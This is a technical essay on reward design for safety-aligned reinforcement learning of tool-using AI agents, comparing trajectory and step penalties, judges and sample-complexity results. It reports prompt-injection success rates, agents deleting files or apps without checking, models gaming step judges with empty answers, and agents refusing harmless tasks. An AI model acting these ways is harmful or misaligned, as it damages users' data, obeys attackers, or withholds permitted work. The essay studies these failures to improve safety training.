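The threshold of λ = 1 for B was specific to a group in which half the rollouts succeeded and half broke the rule. If a share $s$ of the group succeeds and a share $v$ violates, the average reward is $s - \lambda v$, and a rollout that succeeds with one violation has the advantage

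$$(1 - s) - \lambda(1 - v)$$

With $s$ = 0.5 and $v$ = 0.9, λ would have to exceed 5 to make this negative. At $v$ = 1, λ cancels out. If all four rollouts had deleted the directory unchecked, and two of the builds had passed, the rewards would be 1 − λ, 1 − λ, −λ and −λ. Their average is 0.5 − λ, so the advantages are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5 whatever the size of the penalty, the same as with a success-only reward. The penalty therefore has no effect when every rollout is unsafe, which is when the model most needs it, and training continues to reinforce the unsafe rollouts that succeed.

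Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, analyze the case where the reward measures safety alone. If each rollout is safe with probability $p$, independently of the others, a group of $G$ rollouts contains both safe and unsafe ones with probability

$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

The two subtracted terms are the chances that all the rollouts are safe and that all are unsafe. For a group of eight, $P_{\text{mix}}$ is about 99% when $p$ is 0.5, but 34% when $p$ is 0.05 and 8% when it is 0.01. If all eight responses are safe or all eight are unsafe, every advantage is zero, so GRPO treats the two cases the same way. When Chen and colleagues applied plain GRPO to harmful prompts, half of the groups of eight were entirely unsafe.

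They also found that the unsafe responses became more varied as training went on. They attribute this to two terms that GRPO often includes: a bonus for randomness, which encourages exploration, and a term that keeps the model close to its starting point. When the advantages vanish, only these two terms are left. With the equal weights they used, the optimum in their analysis replaces each probability ratio between two unsafe responses with its square root, so a response that was 100 times as likely as another becomes only 10 times as likely. The model spreads its probability more evenly over unsafe responses, with nothing to guide it toward a safe one. Without the bonus for randomness, this second problem should not arise, but the first would remain.

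These experiments used reasoning models answering harmful prompts without tools. Uniform groups also occur in agent training. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) reports that, for agents operating phone interfaces, groups with identical rewards persisted throughout training and tended to become more common.

Some general remedies discard uniform groups, as *RLVP* (2026) notes, which saves computation but leaves the model's most persistent violations uncorrected. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds virtual samples to the group so that updates resume, but this introduces some bias. The model doesn't learn from either remedy what a safe rollout looks like. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-8B, three methods designed to repair vanishing advantages had average safety errors of 16.1% to 16.5%, slightly worse than plain GRPO's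 15.5%.

Their own method, Beacon, reached 1.9%. For unsafe groups, it mainly adds a written safe response to each harmful prompt, which the model learns to imitate alongside the usual updates. For the disk-space task, the equivalent would be a demonstration of the agent listing the directory before deleting anything. In a stripped-down version of Beacon, adding the safe responses cut the average safety error from 5.2% to 2.4% but raised wrongful refusals of harmless prompts from 10.2% to 14.4%. Separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts, and a term that kept the model's behavior on harmless prompts close to the original, reduced wrongful refusals to 1.2%.

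The comparison with plain GRPO overstates Beacon's advantage, because GRPO did not have the safe responses. ThinkSafe, the earlier method that supplied them, reached 4.5% by imitation without reinforcement learning, so much of Beacon's improvement may come from the demonstrations.

### From a pass-or-fail reward to a rubric

Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, used an all-or-nothing reward for tool-using agents. The agent had to issue a valid tool call for a benign request, refuse a malicious one without calling any tool, and ask for approval for a sensitive one, such as deleting a cache directory. The training environment granted or denied approval at random to test whether the agent would comply. The reward multiplied the relevant checks, so failing any of them reduced it to zero.

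This taught the intended behavior very effectively on cases like those in training. A 7-billion-parameter model's score on the team's own test of malicious requests rose from 0.9 to 99.2. But the training did not always generalize. A 14-billion-parameter model trained only against malicious users became more vulnerable to malicious instructions in tool results, and its attack score on the InjecAgent benchmark rose from 12.4 to 51.4. Training against both threats lowered that score to 3.0.

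Sha and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that their agents preserve strong utility. After training against malicious users, the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of whether a model calls the right functions correctly, fell from 95.5 to 68.5. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 95.3 to 84.3. The reward may have caused these drops, since for benign requests it checked whether a tool call was well formed but not whether it was the right call.

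RUBAS, the checklist system that assigns one averaged reward per trajectory, can be read as a successor to this design, and Loye and colleagues used an adapted version of the older reward as their rule-based baseline. Replacing a product with an average gives partial credit, so a rollout that fails one criterion scores higher than one that fails three. A group in which every rollout fails at least one criterion can therefore still produce useful advantages.

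The training set contained 2,000 harmful, 235 sensitive and 118 benign tasks. On Qwen3-8B, RUBAS had a clearly lower average risk than the rule-based reward. On Qwen3-14B the gap was only 1.6 points (24.8% against 26.4%), which could easily be chance because each result comes from a single training run. On GLM-4.7-Flash, RUBAS reduced risk from 37.1% to 28.2%, while the rule-based reward broke the model's ability to call tools in all three attempts. The main benefit of the richer reward may be that it keeps training stable.

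Loye and colleagues also removed each of the four parts of the rubric in turn. Removing the score for the final response lowered safety by 12.0 points, and removing the score for tool use lowered it by 5.7. Removing the score for tool arguments raised measured safety by 6.2 points but lowered function-calling accuracy by 3.8 points.

One of their test cases closely resembles the disk-space example. A user asks the agent to clear unnecessary files and apps from a full phone. The agents trained with the rule-based reward or a safety classifier's verdict looked up the installed apps and deleted two of them, including a banking app, without asking. The RUBAS agent asked the user which apps to remove. This was safer, but it hadn't first called the search tool, which would have returned each app's size and the date of its last use. It had learned to ask before deleting but not to gather this information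 first. Training conversations had at most four turns, which left little room to practice doing both.

### Early refusal and late abort

Suppose a web page contains a planted instruction to send the user's password to a stranger. One agent ignores it. Another opens the password file and starts a message, then stops. A third sends the message. A sensible reward would rank the agents in that order, but two simple penalties do not. In the table below, the second agent commits two violations and the third commits five.

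| Reward | Refuses at once | Stops partway | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for harm in the final state | 0 | 0 | −λ |
| Penalty for any violation | 0 | −λ | −λ |
| Penalty per violation | 0 | −2λ | −5λ |
| Pairwise comparisons won | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A score based on the final state cannot separate the early refusal from the late abort, because no password left the computer in either case. The any-violation penalty separates them but gives an agent that has already opened the file no reason to stop. Counting violations ranks the trajectories correctly if the designer has listed every violation in advance. Pairwise comparison, the method in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, ranks them correctly without such a list if the judge model makes sensible choices.

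The paper tested pairwise comparison against a scalar reward on Qwen2.5-7B. With pairwise comparison, the model refused 87% of harmful tasks, compared with 79% under the scalar reward. It followed malicious instructions planted in the user's prompt 42% of the time instead of 51%, and those planted in tool results 33% instead of 44%. But it also refused more harmless tasks, 15% instead of 10%, and on a separate benchmark it completed fewer of them, 84% instead of 89%.

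*Learning When to Act or Refuse* concludes that scalar rewards miss the timing of unsafe acts. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because its scalar reward was a single label, "appropriate" or "inappropriate." Such a label would probably put the late abort and the completed harm in the same class, but a score from 0 to 10 could separate them. A two-valued label also produces many ties within groups. Training used groups of four, so if the judge rejected 80% of rollouts at random, all four would get the same label in 41% of groups. Only the smaller reward terms for formatting and length would then distinguish the rollouts. Ranking may help partly because it produces fewer ties.

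Ranking solves that problem, but it scores rollouts only relative to one another. Four rollouts share six points, so the average is always 1.5, and a rollout that wins all three of its comparisons gets an advantage of +1.5 from the judge even if all four were unsafe. Training then reinforces the least bad of them. This may lead toward safety over many updates, but the reward has no threshold for when a rollout is acceptable.

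The judge is another source of error. In one training example, a user asked for a summary of research on sound therapy, and the judge compared four rollouts. An answer based on a research file came first with 2.5 points, but a refusal came second with 2, ahead of two general answers, even though the judge was instructed that the agent should not refuse benign tasks. In one training run, the judge also favored the trajectory it saw first in about 60% of comparisons. The order was random, so this adds noise without favoring any kind of behavior.

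### What a whole-episode judge can see

One strength of judging the whole episode is that the judge can use context, since the meaning of a call often depends on what came before it. The same delete command is a violation in rollout B but would be acceptable in rollout A, where the agent has already listed the directory's contents. The rubric template in RUBAS can require one tool to come before another and limit how often the agent calls a tool. For tasks where the danger becomes visible only after a tool call, the rubric has to check whether the agent then refused or carried on. A judge of single calls can account for some of this context if it has the full history, but only a judge that waits can consider later events, including harm that builds up over a series of innocent-looking calls.

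A whole-episode judge can also detect excessive caution, which a penalty on unsafe calls would miss because an agent that does nothing makes no unsafe calls. After the pairwise training in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Microsoft's Phi-4 refused 19% of harmless tasks, down from 43%. But it also refused fewer harmful tasks (88%, down from 94%), and malicious instructions in the user's prompt succeeded 28% of the time, up from 19%.

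Perhaps the best reason to wait until the end of the episode is that the agent may repair its mistakes. Suppose the agent in rollout B realizes at call 6 that it has deleted something important and restores it from a backup. The any-violation penalty still subtracts the full λ, so restoring the files doesn't increase the agent's reward unless the build needs them. A judge that sees the whole episode can reduce the penalty. With λ = 0.5 and a reduction of 0.3 for repair, a careful success would earn 1, a success with a repaired deletion 0.8, and one with an unrepaired deletion 0.5. Removing the whole penalty would be a mistake, because the agent could then delete first and check afterward without losing any reward, and some of the directories it deletes will have no backup.

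## What does a penalty on the single unsafe call teach?

When a rule or a judge flags a call, a step-level penalty lowers the advantage of only that call's tokens. In the disk-space example, subtracting λ = 0.5 from the advantage of each unchecked deletion changes two of the forty calls and leaves the rest at their success-only advantages. The last column shows the effect of centering the penalty first, as GRPO does with rewards.

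| Rollout | Call 3 | Build | Other nine calls | Call 3, uncentered penalty | Call 3, centered penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | checks the directory | passes | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| B | deletes it unchecked | passes | +0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |
| C | checks the directory | fails | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| D | deletes it unchecked | fails | −0.5 | −1 | −0.75 |

With the uncentered penalty, the deletion in B gets no credit for the passing build, while the nine calls around it keep full credit. Over the group, the pushes add up to −1 on the deletion and 0 on the check, compared with −0.5 and +0.5 under the trajectory-level penalty, so the gap between the two choices is 1 in both cases. If call 3 is the agent's only chance to break the rule, both penalties have the same average effect on that choice. λ also has to exceed the same threshold, $p_s - p_c$, under both.

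Unlike a trajectory-level penalty, a step-level penalty doesn't fall on the harmless calls in B and D, which removes a source of noise. Each further unchecked deletion adds another penalty of λ, so the agent still has a reason to stop after the first. But a strict step-level penalty also skips the calls that led to the violation, so it would not discourage the agent from opening the cluttered directory where it tends to delete carelessly. The model learns to choose each call as if it had no effect on later violations. The scheme in *DeepSeekMath*, which adds later steps' scores to a step's advantage, would discourage those earlier calls but bring back some of the noise.

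### Centering the penalty

The average penalty at call 3 is 0.25. Relative to that average, the deletions have an advantage of −0.25 and the checks have an advantage of +0.25, so the checks now get explicit credit for being the safer choice. These are the same advantages that call 3 had under the trajectory-level penalty.

Centering at call 3 has a serious drawback. If all four rollouts delete the directory unchecked, the average penalty is 0.5 and each deletion's centered penalty is zero, so training does not discourage the violation. The same happens with a trajectory-level penalty. An uncentered penalty would still subtract 0.5 from each deletion, which is probably the best reason not to center it.

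An uncentered penalty doesn't show the model what to do instead, though. As the penalized deletion command becomes less likely, most of the probability it loses goes to whatever else the model was already likely to write. That could be a different command that performs the same deletion.

Comparing calls at the same position also requires the rollouts to be at similar points in the task, and after thirty calls they rarely are. A designer can instead center the penalties on their average over all the calls in the group. With two flagged calls out of 40, the average penalty is 0.025, so each flagged deletion gets −0.475 from the penalty and every other call gets +0.025. If all four rollouts delete without checking, each deletion still gets −0.45.

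### RLVP

*RLVP*, by Bojie Li of Pine AI and Noah Shi of the University of Washington, is the most developed version of this idea. Pine AI's assistant makes phone calls for its users, and the paper's main examples are rules that a reward for results would miss, such as not phoning people outside business hours. A program checks each tool call against the state of the environment before the call. The call's tokens receive a penalty of λ if it breaks a rule and a credit of β if it meets an outstanding requirement, such as completing authentication. *RLVP* normalizes these step scores separately from the task reward before adding the two together, so that the task reward does not outweigh the rare penalties.

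Its theoretical argument concerns variance within a group. Suppose that a rollout's reward is $R = O + \beta\Phi$, where $O$ is the outcome and $\Phi$ is a score for how the agent got there. Then

$$\text{Var}(R) = \text{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\text{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\text{Cov}(O, \Phi)$$

If every rollout fails, or every rollout succeeds, the first and last terms are zero and only differences in $\Phi$ can produce an update. In the disk-space group, let $\Phi$ be −1 for a rollout with a violation and 0 otherwise, with β = 0.5. The outcome contributes 0.25, the penalty contributes 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, and the covariance is zero because deletions and checks succeed equally often. If deletions succeeded more often than checks, the covariance would be negative, because successful rollouts would be penalized more often than failed ones.

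The formula shows when a score can have an effect, but variance alone doesn't guarantee a good effect. The formula also describes a single summed reward per rollout, whereas *RLVP* applies its penalties to individual calls.

The main safety result comes from TerminalBench, a benchmark in which agents run real shell commands in a container. The rules flagged destructive commands such as forced recursive deletion or dropping a database. *RLVP* trained Qwen3-4B five times with the penalty and five times on the outcome alone:

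| | With penalty | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 ± 0.63 | 3.71 ± 0.52 |
| Task success | 0.097 ± 0.060 | 0.122 ± 0.076 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

Violations fell by more than 80%, and every run with the penalty had fewer violations than any run without it. The difference in task success was well within the variation between runs. The agent did not reduce violations by doing less.

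The biggest weakness is that both versions solved only about a tenth of the tasks. When a model almost never succeeds, a destructive shortcut rarely earns a reward, so the penalty has little to outweigh. A more capable model might gain much more from its shortcuts. *RLVP* predicts that the benefit will persist at higher success rates but doesn't test this. It also uses its own handwritten rules both to apply the penalty and to count violations, so a model that learned to destroy files with a command the rules don't list would look safe.

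The TerminalBench comparison has no trajectory-level penalty, so it shows that penalizing individual calls works, but not that it works better than penalizing whole trajectories. *RLVP* reports a closer comparison on multi-stage file tasks. Combining the same credits and penalties into one reward per rollout doubled the number of episodes the model needed to reach a set success rate. But this measures how fast the model learned the task and provides little evidence about safety.

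Another experiment confirms that a model can learn from step scores even when every rollout fails. An 8-billion-parameter model tried to fix software bugs and solved essentially none. Training on the outcome alone left its behavior unchanged. With step scores, it ran more tests and largely stopped repeating failed commands and submitting untested edits, though it still fixed no bugs.

### Design rules for step penalties

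*RLVP* gives four rules for designing such a penalty. One is to penalize specific actions and never a lack of progress, because the easiest way for an agent to avoid unproductive steps is to take no steps. In the disk-space task, the designer should penalize deleting without checking, but not penalize a call just because it frees no space.

Another is to keep the task reward as the main training signal. When *RLVP* trained a model with a penalty but no task reward, the model stopped attempting the task in every run.

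The paper also recommends pairing each penalty with a credit for the compliant action, such as listing the directory before deleting it. Without the credit, models learned to comply more slowly and less reliably.

The last rule is that the model must sometimes try the compliant action, and the test for that action must be hard to game. *RLVP* built a task in which the agent had to read an access-control file and request access before writing to a protected file. The model never read the access-control file on its own, so there was nothing for a reward to reinforce, and every method that relied on rewards alone failed completely. A single demonstration raised success on new versions of the task to 100%.

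These rules do not make up for a badly chosen penalty. On an airline customer-service benchmark, generic rules such as confirming before making a change led the model to stop making risky calls, including the ones customers needed. Rules taken from the airline's policy avoided this but still didn't beat outcome-only training on average. The hard part of the benchmark was working out which permitted change the customer wanted, and no rule about single calls captures that.

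### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Reinforcement-learning researchers have long worried that extra rewards will distract an agent from its task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* which extra rewards are guaranteed not to. Let a potential $\Phi$ assign a number to every state, and let γ be the discount on future rewards. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ may then earn an additional

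$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With γ = 1, the terms cancel over an episode, leaving the potential of the last state minus that of the first. Rollouts of one task start in the same state, so if all final states have the same potential, every rollout receives the same total from these terms and the ranking of policies does not change. The paper also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best.

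Suppose the potential rises from 0 to 0.3 once the agent has listed the directory, and returns to 0 when the episode ends. The first listing immediately earns 0.3, later listings earn nothing, and the agent loses the 0.3 at the end. A flat bonus of 0.3 per listing would let the agent keep collecting reward by listing the same directory over and over. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of reward design to rewards that don't have the potential-based form. *RLVP* limits the problem by giving credit only for requirements that are still unmet.

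A safety penalty should not have this guarantee, because it must be able to change which policy is best. Rollouts A and B both earn 1 under the success-only reward, and a potential-based reward would leave them tied. In the earlier case where skipping the check raised the pass rate by 20 points, the best policy under the success-only reward was to delete without checking. A safety penalty has to change that policy, even though doing so lowers the pass rate by those 20 points.

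If the safe route and the shortcut succeed equally often, the penalty steers the agent toward the safe route without lowering its success rate. *RLVP* calls its rules outcome-neutral in this sense, though it also observes that breaking them often improves apparent success. It recommends phasing out the step scores once the agent complies. That seems safe if the rule is neutral, but if the shortcut raises the pass rate, further training on success alone would favor the shortcut once the penalty is gone.

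### When a small penalty isn't small

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found that GRPO's usual normalization can prevent a small weight from limiting a step score's side effects. Wang trained agents on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and gave them a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. The 1999 guarantee for potential-based rewards doesn't cover this reward. Although it was a difference between successive scores, those scores depended on the model's own predictions as well as the state of the environment.

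Every ALFWorld run that kept this reward under standard normalization collapsed. The agents learned to stay in situations they could predict perfectly, and they completed almost no tasks. Reducing the reward's weight from 0.1 to 0.01 made no difference, because when every rollout in a group fails, the small extra rewards are the main differences between rollouts, and dividing by their standard deviation cancels the weight.

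The same happens with penalties. In the disk-space example with two flagged calls out of 40, dividing by the standard deviation gives each deletion a penalty of −4.4 and every other call a bonus of about +0.2, whether λ is 0.5 or 0.005. With only one flagged call, the penalty is −6.2. A designer who normalizes this way has to apply λ afterward to control the size of the penalty.

Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation removed the problem in Wang's experiments. Success was 51.6% with the extra reward and 52.6% without it. Normalizing the two rewards separately prevented the collapse, but success was only 31.2%, compared with 49.5% for ordinary training. Most of these figures come from single runs.

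*GDPO* (2026) nonetheless makes a case for normalizing each part of a multi-part reward separately. Suppose one group contains a clean success and a clean failure, and another contains a clean success and a failure with a violation. The gap in total reward is larger in the second group, but dividing each total by its group's standard deviation makes the two gaps equal. Normalizing success and safety separately keeps the second group's gap larger.

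Penalties for violations are probably less dangerous than Wang's prediction reward, because they stop varying once the agent complies. In Wang's account, a signal does damage as long as it varies within groups and dominates the advantage. Replacing the prediction reward with random noise also cut success to 23.4%, though it did not cause a full collapse. This result qualifies the variance argument in *RLVP*, since the noise supplied plenty of variance and only made training worse.

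### False alarms over long episodes

A judge that inspects every call has many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 1% of safe calls, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong penalty in a safe episode of 50 calls is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39.5\%$$

At 100 calls it is 63%. Current judges are often worse than this, according to tests in *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026). In the table below, TS-Guard is the history-aware judge from *ToolSafe*, and the last column applies the formula above.

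| Judge | Safe actions it passes | Unsafe actions it catches | Chance of a false alarm in 50 safe calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 98.9% | 22.2% | 42% |
| TS-Guard | 94.4% | 74.7% | 94% |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 42.3% | 96.4% | over 99.9% |
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 98.8% | over 99.9% |

The only judge with a false-alarm rate near 1% misses more than three-quarters of unsafe actions. When unsafe calls are rare, false alarms make up a larger share of the penalties. If 10 calls in 1,000 are unsafe, TS-Guard would catch about 7 and wrongly flag about 55 safe ones, so nearly nine in ten penalties would fall on safe calls. Test sets probably contain more borderline cases than ordinary work does, so error rates in training could be lower.

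How much a false alarm matters depends on where the penalty is applied. With a strict, uncentered step-level penalty, a false alarm affects one call. If the judge's errors are random, they add the same expected penalty to every option at a given step, so they add noise without favoring any option. With an any-violation penalty, the same false alarm would lower the reward for the whole episode. The 39.5% figure is therefore a stronger objection to building a trajectory-level penalty out of step-level verdicts than to penalizing single calls.

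Systematic errors are more harmful. A judge that flags every deletion, including the careful ones in A and C, teaches the agent not to delete files at all, and more data would only reinforce this. Normalization can also magnify an isolated mistake. If the judge wrongly flagged one call in a group of 40 safe calls, that call would receive the penalty of −6.2 calculated above.

One remedy is to balance the judge's errors during training. Zheng and colleagues did this by giving more weight to whichever class of actions the judge got wrong more often. When they used this judge to block calls on the AgentDojo benchmark, agents completed 90.7% of harmless tasks instead of 85.3%, and successful attacks rose by only 0.3 points. They did not use the judge's verdicts as a training penalty.

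*RLVP* tried this with a copy of the model as the judge. The judge caught every violation, and about 6% of its flags were wrong. Training on its verdicts produced no task success in any of three runs, while training with an exact rule produced an average success rate of 33%. *RLVP* attributes the difference to the false alarms. The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest, because 33% with a standard deviation of 47 points is what one fully successful run and two complete failures would give. Violations also varied a lot between runs with the exact rule, though on average there were less than half as many as in the runs with the judge.

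### Summed step scores

If a step's advantage includes the scores of later steps, the judge's false alarms can add up to a penalty on longer episodes. With λ = 0.5 and a 1% false-alarm rate, the average penalty per safe call is 0.005. A careful 50-call episode therefore loses 0.25 on average, compared with 0.10 for a hasty 20-call episode. This gives the agent an incentive to skip checks, even if the judge flags them no more often than other safe calls.

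Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found a related problem in mathematics. They trained a step judge on the human labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step* and used its scores to train other models. With the usual summed scores, training had collapsed by its 25th step, and by the 80th the model's average over five benchmarks was around 30%, down from 39.5% at the start. The judge gave high scores to steps that planned a solution and low scores to incorrect solution steps, so the model learned to plan without solving anything.

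One remedy is to replace the sum of the step scores with their minimum. The worst step and every step before it receive the worst step's score, and later steps receive nothing. With the step judge alone, this method averaged 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from training on final answers. On one benchmark, it matched the answer-trained model's accuracy in about 30% as many training steps.

The minimum is less suitable for safety because, like the any-violation penalty, it adds no penalty for a second, equally bad deletion. The sum is also less of a problem when an exact rule supplies the scores, because safe calls then score zero and a trajectory isn't penalized for length alone.

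Using the minimum did not stop the model from gaming the judge, either. Around training step 270, models trained only on the judge's scores began to write responses such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. The judge scored these highly because it evaluated each step without information about whether a solution would follow. Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. For agents, the equivalent might be a reliable check of the final state on a sample of tasks, alongside the step judge.

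Cheng and colleagues also tried comparing each step with the average step score of other responses. This penalized longer responses more, and the model learned to put its whole answer into one very long step. An agent could easily do much the same by putting ten shell commands into one script. A penalty that counts flagged calls would then apply only once to several deletions, so the rules should check the commands inside each call.

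### Do penalties for failed code hurt?

*Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) cites *ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) as evidence that penalties on intermediate steps can interfere with learning. *ToRL* trained models to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and an incorrect one −1, and in one experiment a response containing code that failed to run lost another 0.5. Kumar and colleagues say this penalty hurt performance, but Li and colleagues reported only that it did not improve performance. They guessed that it might encourage models to write overly simple code.

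The experiment doesn't test step-level penalties, because the 0.5 penalty reduced the reward for the whole response. Every token therefore shared it, including the correct reasoning around the failed code.

Later work suggests the size of the penalty matters. In *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025), a reward for working code, weighted at 0.1, raised peak accuracy from 37.9% to 43.1% in one set-up and from 38.3% to 41.0% in another. A weight of 0.5 made performance worse, according to the paper because it discouraged the model from experimenting with code.

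Kumar and colleagues themselves got good results with finer-grained credit. They trained a second network to estimate the chance of a correct final answer, and scored each part of an episode by how much it changed that estimate. The scores always sum to the final reward minus the initial estimate, so a longer episode can't accumulate extra credit. On three search benchmarks, their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.2%, compared with 35.5% for the best earlier method they tested. But like GiGPO, this method only redistributes credit for success, so it would not penalize the deletion in B for being unsafe.

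Failed code is also a poor proxy for a safety violation. An error message often helps the model fix its program, so penalizing errors discourages something useful. By contrast, an agent that deletes a directory without checking it learns little more than it would have by listing the contents first.

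## How many examples does each kind of penalty need, in theory?

An episode labeled only "unsafe" contains at least one call that broke a rule, but the label doesn't show which one. With enough episodes, a learner can still identify which calls break the rule, because they appear in unsafe episodes more often than other calls do. Theorists have calculated how many more labeled episodes this takes than learning from a label on every call. The difference depends mainly on how the label combines the steps. The number of extra episodes is moderate if the label gives a total, such as the number of violations, but can grow exponentially with the length of the episode if the label shows only whether every step went right.

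### Horizon and coverage

Most of these results concern offline reinforcement learning, in which the learner gets a fixed set of recorded episodes and cannot try anything new. The horizon, $H$, is the number of steps in an episode. Coverage describes how well the recordings represent the behavior that the learner should adopt. Step coverage is the largest value, over all situations and actions, of the ratio

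$$C = \frac{\text{how often the desired agent takes this action in this situation}}{\text{how often the recorded agent did}}$$

Trajectory coverage is the same ratio for whole episodes. Lower numbers are better in both cases.

Suppose the recorded agent made the right choice half the time at each of 20 steps. An ideal agent makes each right choice twice as often, so step coverage is 2. But the ideal agent gets all 20 choices right in every episode, while the recorded agent did so about once in a million episodes ($2^{20}$ is 1,048,576), so trajectory coverage is about a million. If the recorded agent had chosen correctly 90% of the time at each step, step coverage would be 1.1 and trajectory coverage 8.2.

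### When the label is a total

Learning from episode labels might seem to require good trajectory coverage, which would make it hopeless for long tasks. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that step coverage is enough if the label is the sum of the step rewards. Their method looks for step rewards whose totals best match the recorded labels, then treats these estimates as if they were real step labels. With $n$ episodes, the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most on the order of

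$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The horizon appears only as a power of $H$, so the number of episodes needed grows polynomially with length and not exponentially.

When an estimate is fitted to totals, its errors on individual calls can cancel. It could assign too large a penalty to call 3 and too small a penalty to call 7, and the totals would still match. A new policy that made only one of the two calls would then get the wrong score.

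The proof handles this by considering situations that many recorded episodes pass through. Suppose the agent often reaches the same situation at step 10 by different routes, and goes on from it in different ways. If the future depends only on the current situation, what happens after step 10 varies independently of what came before. If the accumulated error differed between routes, later errors couldn't cancel it every time, and some totals would be wrong. So if the totals match, the accumulated error must be nearly the same for every route into a frequently reached situation. The argument fails for situations that the recorded agent rarely reached, but good step coverage means that the new policy rarely reaches them either.

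This argument applies less well to language models. If the "situation" is the full text so far, different routes never lead to the same situation, and the last situation contains the whole trajectory. Step coverage is then the same as trajectory coverage, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge for models that treat each token as an action. The guarantee is useful for an agent only if a short summary, such as whether it has listed the directory, captures everything that matters for later steps.

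Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out the exact power of $H$. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and the learned policy may fall short of the best one by ε in total reward. With constant step coverage, and ignoring logarithmic factors, learning from totals takes on the order of

$$\frac{H^4}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ episodes, compared with at least } \frac{H^3}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ for step labels.}$$

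For 20 steps and a shortfall of 2, a tenth of the maximum reward, these expressions give 40,000 and 2,000. The true numbers could differ by a large constant factor, so only the ratio of 20 means much. (The exponents are not comparable with the formula above, because Jia and colleagues scale the total reward to at most 1.)

Trajectory-level labels need more examples because they dilute the effect of each step. In Ren and Xie's hardest case, each step has two options, one of which is better by a small amount Δ. The trajectory's label is randomly either 0 or $H$, with an average equal to the true total, so choosing the better option at one step raises the chance of the high label by only Δ/$H$. Equally coarse labels on each step would reflect the full difference Δ, which would reduce the number of examples needed in this case by a factor of $H^2$. The general comparison gives a factor of only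 $H$ because other cases are harder for step labels.

These bounds are on the number of episodes, not labels. $H^3$ episodes with $H$ labels each need as many labels as $H^4$ episodes with one label each, so the theoretical saving from step labels may disappear if people have to write every label. But the saving remains if a program can check each call with almost no compute, as in *RLVP*.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a related result for training a judge instead of an agent. If no step in a chain of $n$ reasoning steps is redundant, learning from outcomes should take about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples as learning from step labels, or about 6.7 times as many for 20 steps. The measured ratio on MATH, a set of competition problems, was 4.8.

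### When one bad call spoils the label

However, Ren and Xie proved that any offline learner may need on the order of $2^H$ episodes if the label shows only whether all the steps succeeded.

The hard case works like a combination lock. An agent makes 20 calls, choosing each time between a safe option and one that breaks a rule, but the learner doesn't know which is which. In the recorded data, the agent chose at random every time. An episode gets the label "safe" only if all 20 choices were safe, which happens about once in a million episodes.

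Every other episode has the label "unsafe," which eliminates just one of the million or so possible combinations. Even a strong hint would not help much. Suppose someone tells the learner that the right combination is one of two candidates. Until one of those exact sequences turns up in the recordings, the labels are the same whichever candidate is correct. With $n$ episodes, the chance that either has turned up is at most $n/2^{H-1}$. In the worst case, the learned policy's chance of a fully safe episode therefore falls short of the ideal by at least

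$$\frac{1}{4}\left(1 - \frac{n}{2^{H-1}}\right)$$

on average. With 20 calls and 262,144 episodes, the shortfall is still at least one-eighth. After a million episodes, there is still a chance of about 39% that no safe one has appeared.

Step coverage is 2 in this example, as good as in the cases where learning from totals works. The difficulty comes from the label. The same recordings would be easy to learn from if each episode came with more detail:

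| Label on each episode | Episodes needed for 20 calls |
|---|---|
| Which calls broke a rule | 1 |
| How many calls broke a rule | about 20 |
| Whether any call broke a rule | about 1,000,000 |

One episode is enough in the first row because each call has only two options, and the label on one determines the label on the other. In the second row, each exact count gives one equation in 20 unknowns, so about 20 such equations determine the answer.

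The any-violation penalty has this all-or-nothing form. If $v_t$ is 1 when call $t$ breaks a rule and 0 when it doesn't, an episode is safe when

$$\prod_{t=1}^{H}(1 - v_t) = 1$$

A single violation makes the product zero, so this label doesn't distinguish one violation from several. A count of violations, as in the penalty λ$N$, gives the learner the total, which is a good reason to prefer it even if the judge doesn't reveal which calls it flagged. In practice, a judge that can count violations can usually also identify them.

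### How often agents face the hard case

The lock is an extreme example because the recorded agent breaks a rule on half of its calls. If each of 20 calls instead had an independent 1% chance of a violation, $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%, of episodes would be safe. A safe label is as informative as 20 step labels, since it means every call in the episode was safe. An unsafe label doesn't identify which calls were violations, but about 91% of unsafe episodes would contain exactly one.

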